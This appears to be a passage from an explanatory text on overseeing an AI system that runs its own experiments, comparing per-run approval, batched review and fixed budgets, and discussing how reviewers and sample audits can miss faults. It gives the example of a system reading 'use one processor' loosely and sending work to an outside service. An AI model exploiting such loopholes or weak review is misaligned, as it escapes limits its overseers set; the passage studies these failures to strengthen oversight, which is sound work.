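|---|---|---|---|
| What the person reads | 100 proposals | Ten lists of ten proposals | One description of the limits |
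| Review time | 16.7 hours | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| When new results can affect the next proposal | After every run | After every tenth run | After every run |
| Who picks the next run | The person | The person, ten at a time | The system |
| What the person can miss | A fault in one proposal | A fault in one of ten, or in how they combine | Anything that the limits allow |

Batches keep a person in the loop at less than a third of the cost, but the search becomes less responsive because all ten proposals in a batch have to start from the same version of the program. If the team adopted only the best change from each batch, 15 successive improvements would take at least 15 batches, or seven and a half hours of review. It could adopt several changes from one batch, but nobody would have tested them together.

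When a person approves a fixed budget instead of each experiment, the system picks each run after seeing the last result, so it is an agent within those limits. The person then has to judge whether every experiment the limits permit is acceptable. The answer may well be yes for 100 five-minute runs on one processor, without network access, on a small model that the team will delete afterwards. If the system has a cloud account with a large balance, nobody could sensibly conclude that in an hour.

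The limits also have to hold when the system interprets them in an unexpected way. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists this among the problems with confined AI systems, since an AI's understanding of "resources" or "staying inside the box" can change as it learns more. For example, a system told to use one processor might ask an outside service to do the calculation, because the instruction doesn't clearly forbid it. Running the system on a machine with no network connection prevents this, however the system interprets the instruction.

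Even when people must approve every run, they may not really be deciding, a weakness that the table does not show. If a reviewer approves all 100 proposals, the same experiments run as would have run without a reviewer. The approval record looks the same whether all the proposals were good or the reviewer stopped reading after the first 20.

A team can test a reviewer by planting faulty proposals and counting how many the reviewer rejects, as long as the scaffold never runs a planted one. A small trial doesn't prove much, because a reviewer who catches only 55 per cent of faults would still catch all five planted ones about one time in 20. Checking a sample after the runs is weaker still. If two of the 100 experiments were harmful, somebody who read ten at random would have only a 19 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one.

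The delay from approving a run, or from setting it up by hand, matters less the longer the run takes. Ten minutes of review adds only about 0.05 per cent to a two-week training job. Long jobs on large models are also the most likely to produce something dangerous, so a laboratory could approve each of these jobs individually and give small, isolated experiments a fixed budget. In either case, requests for more processors, network access or permission to edit the evaluation should go back to a person, because they change the limits that person approved.
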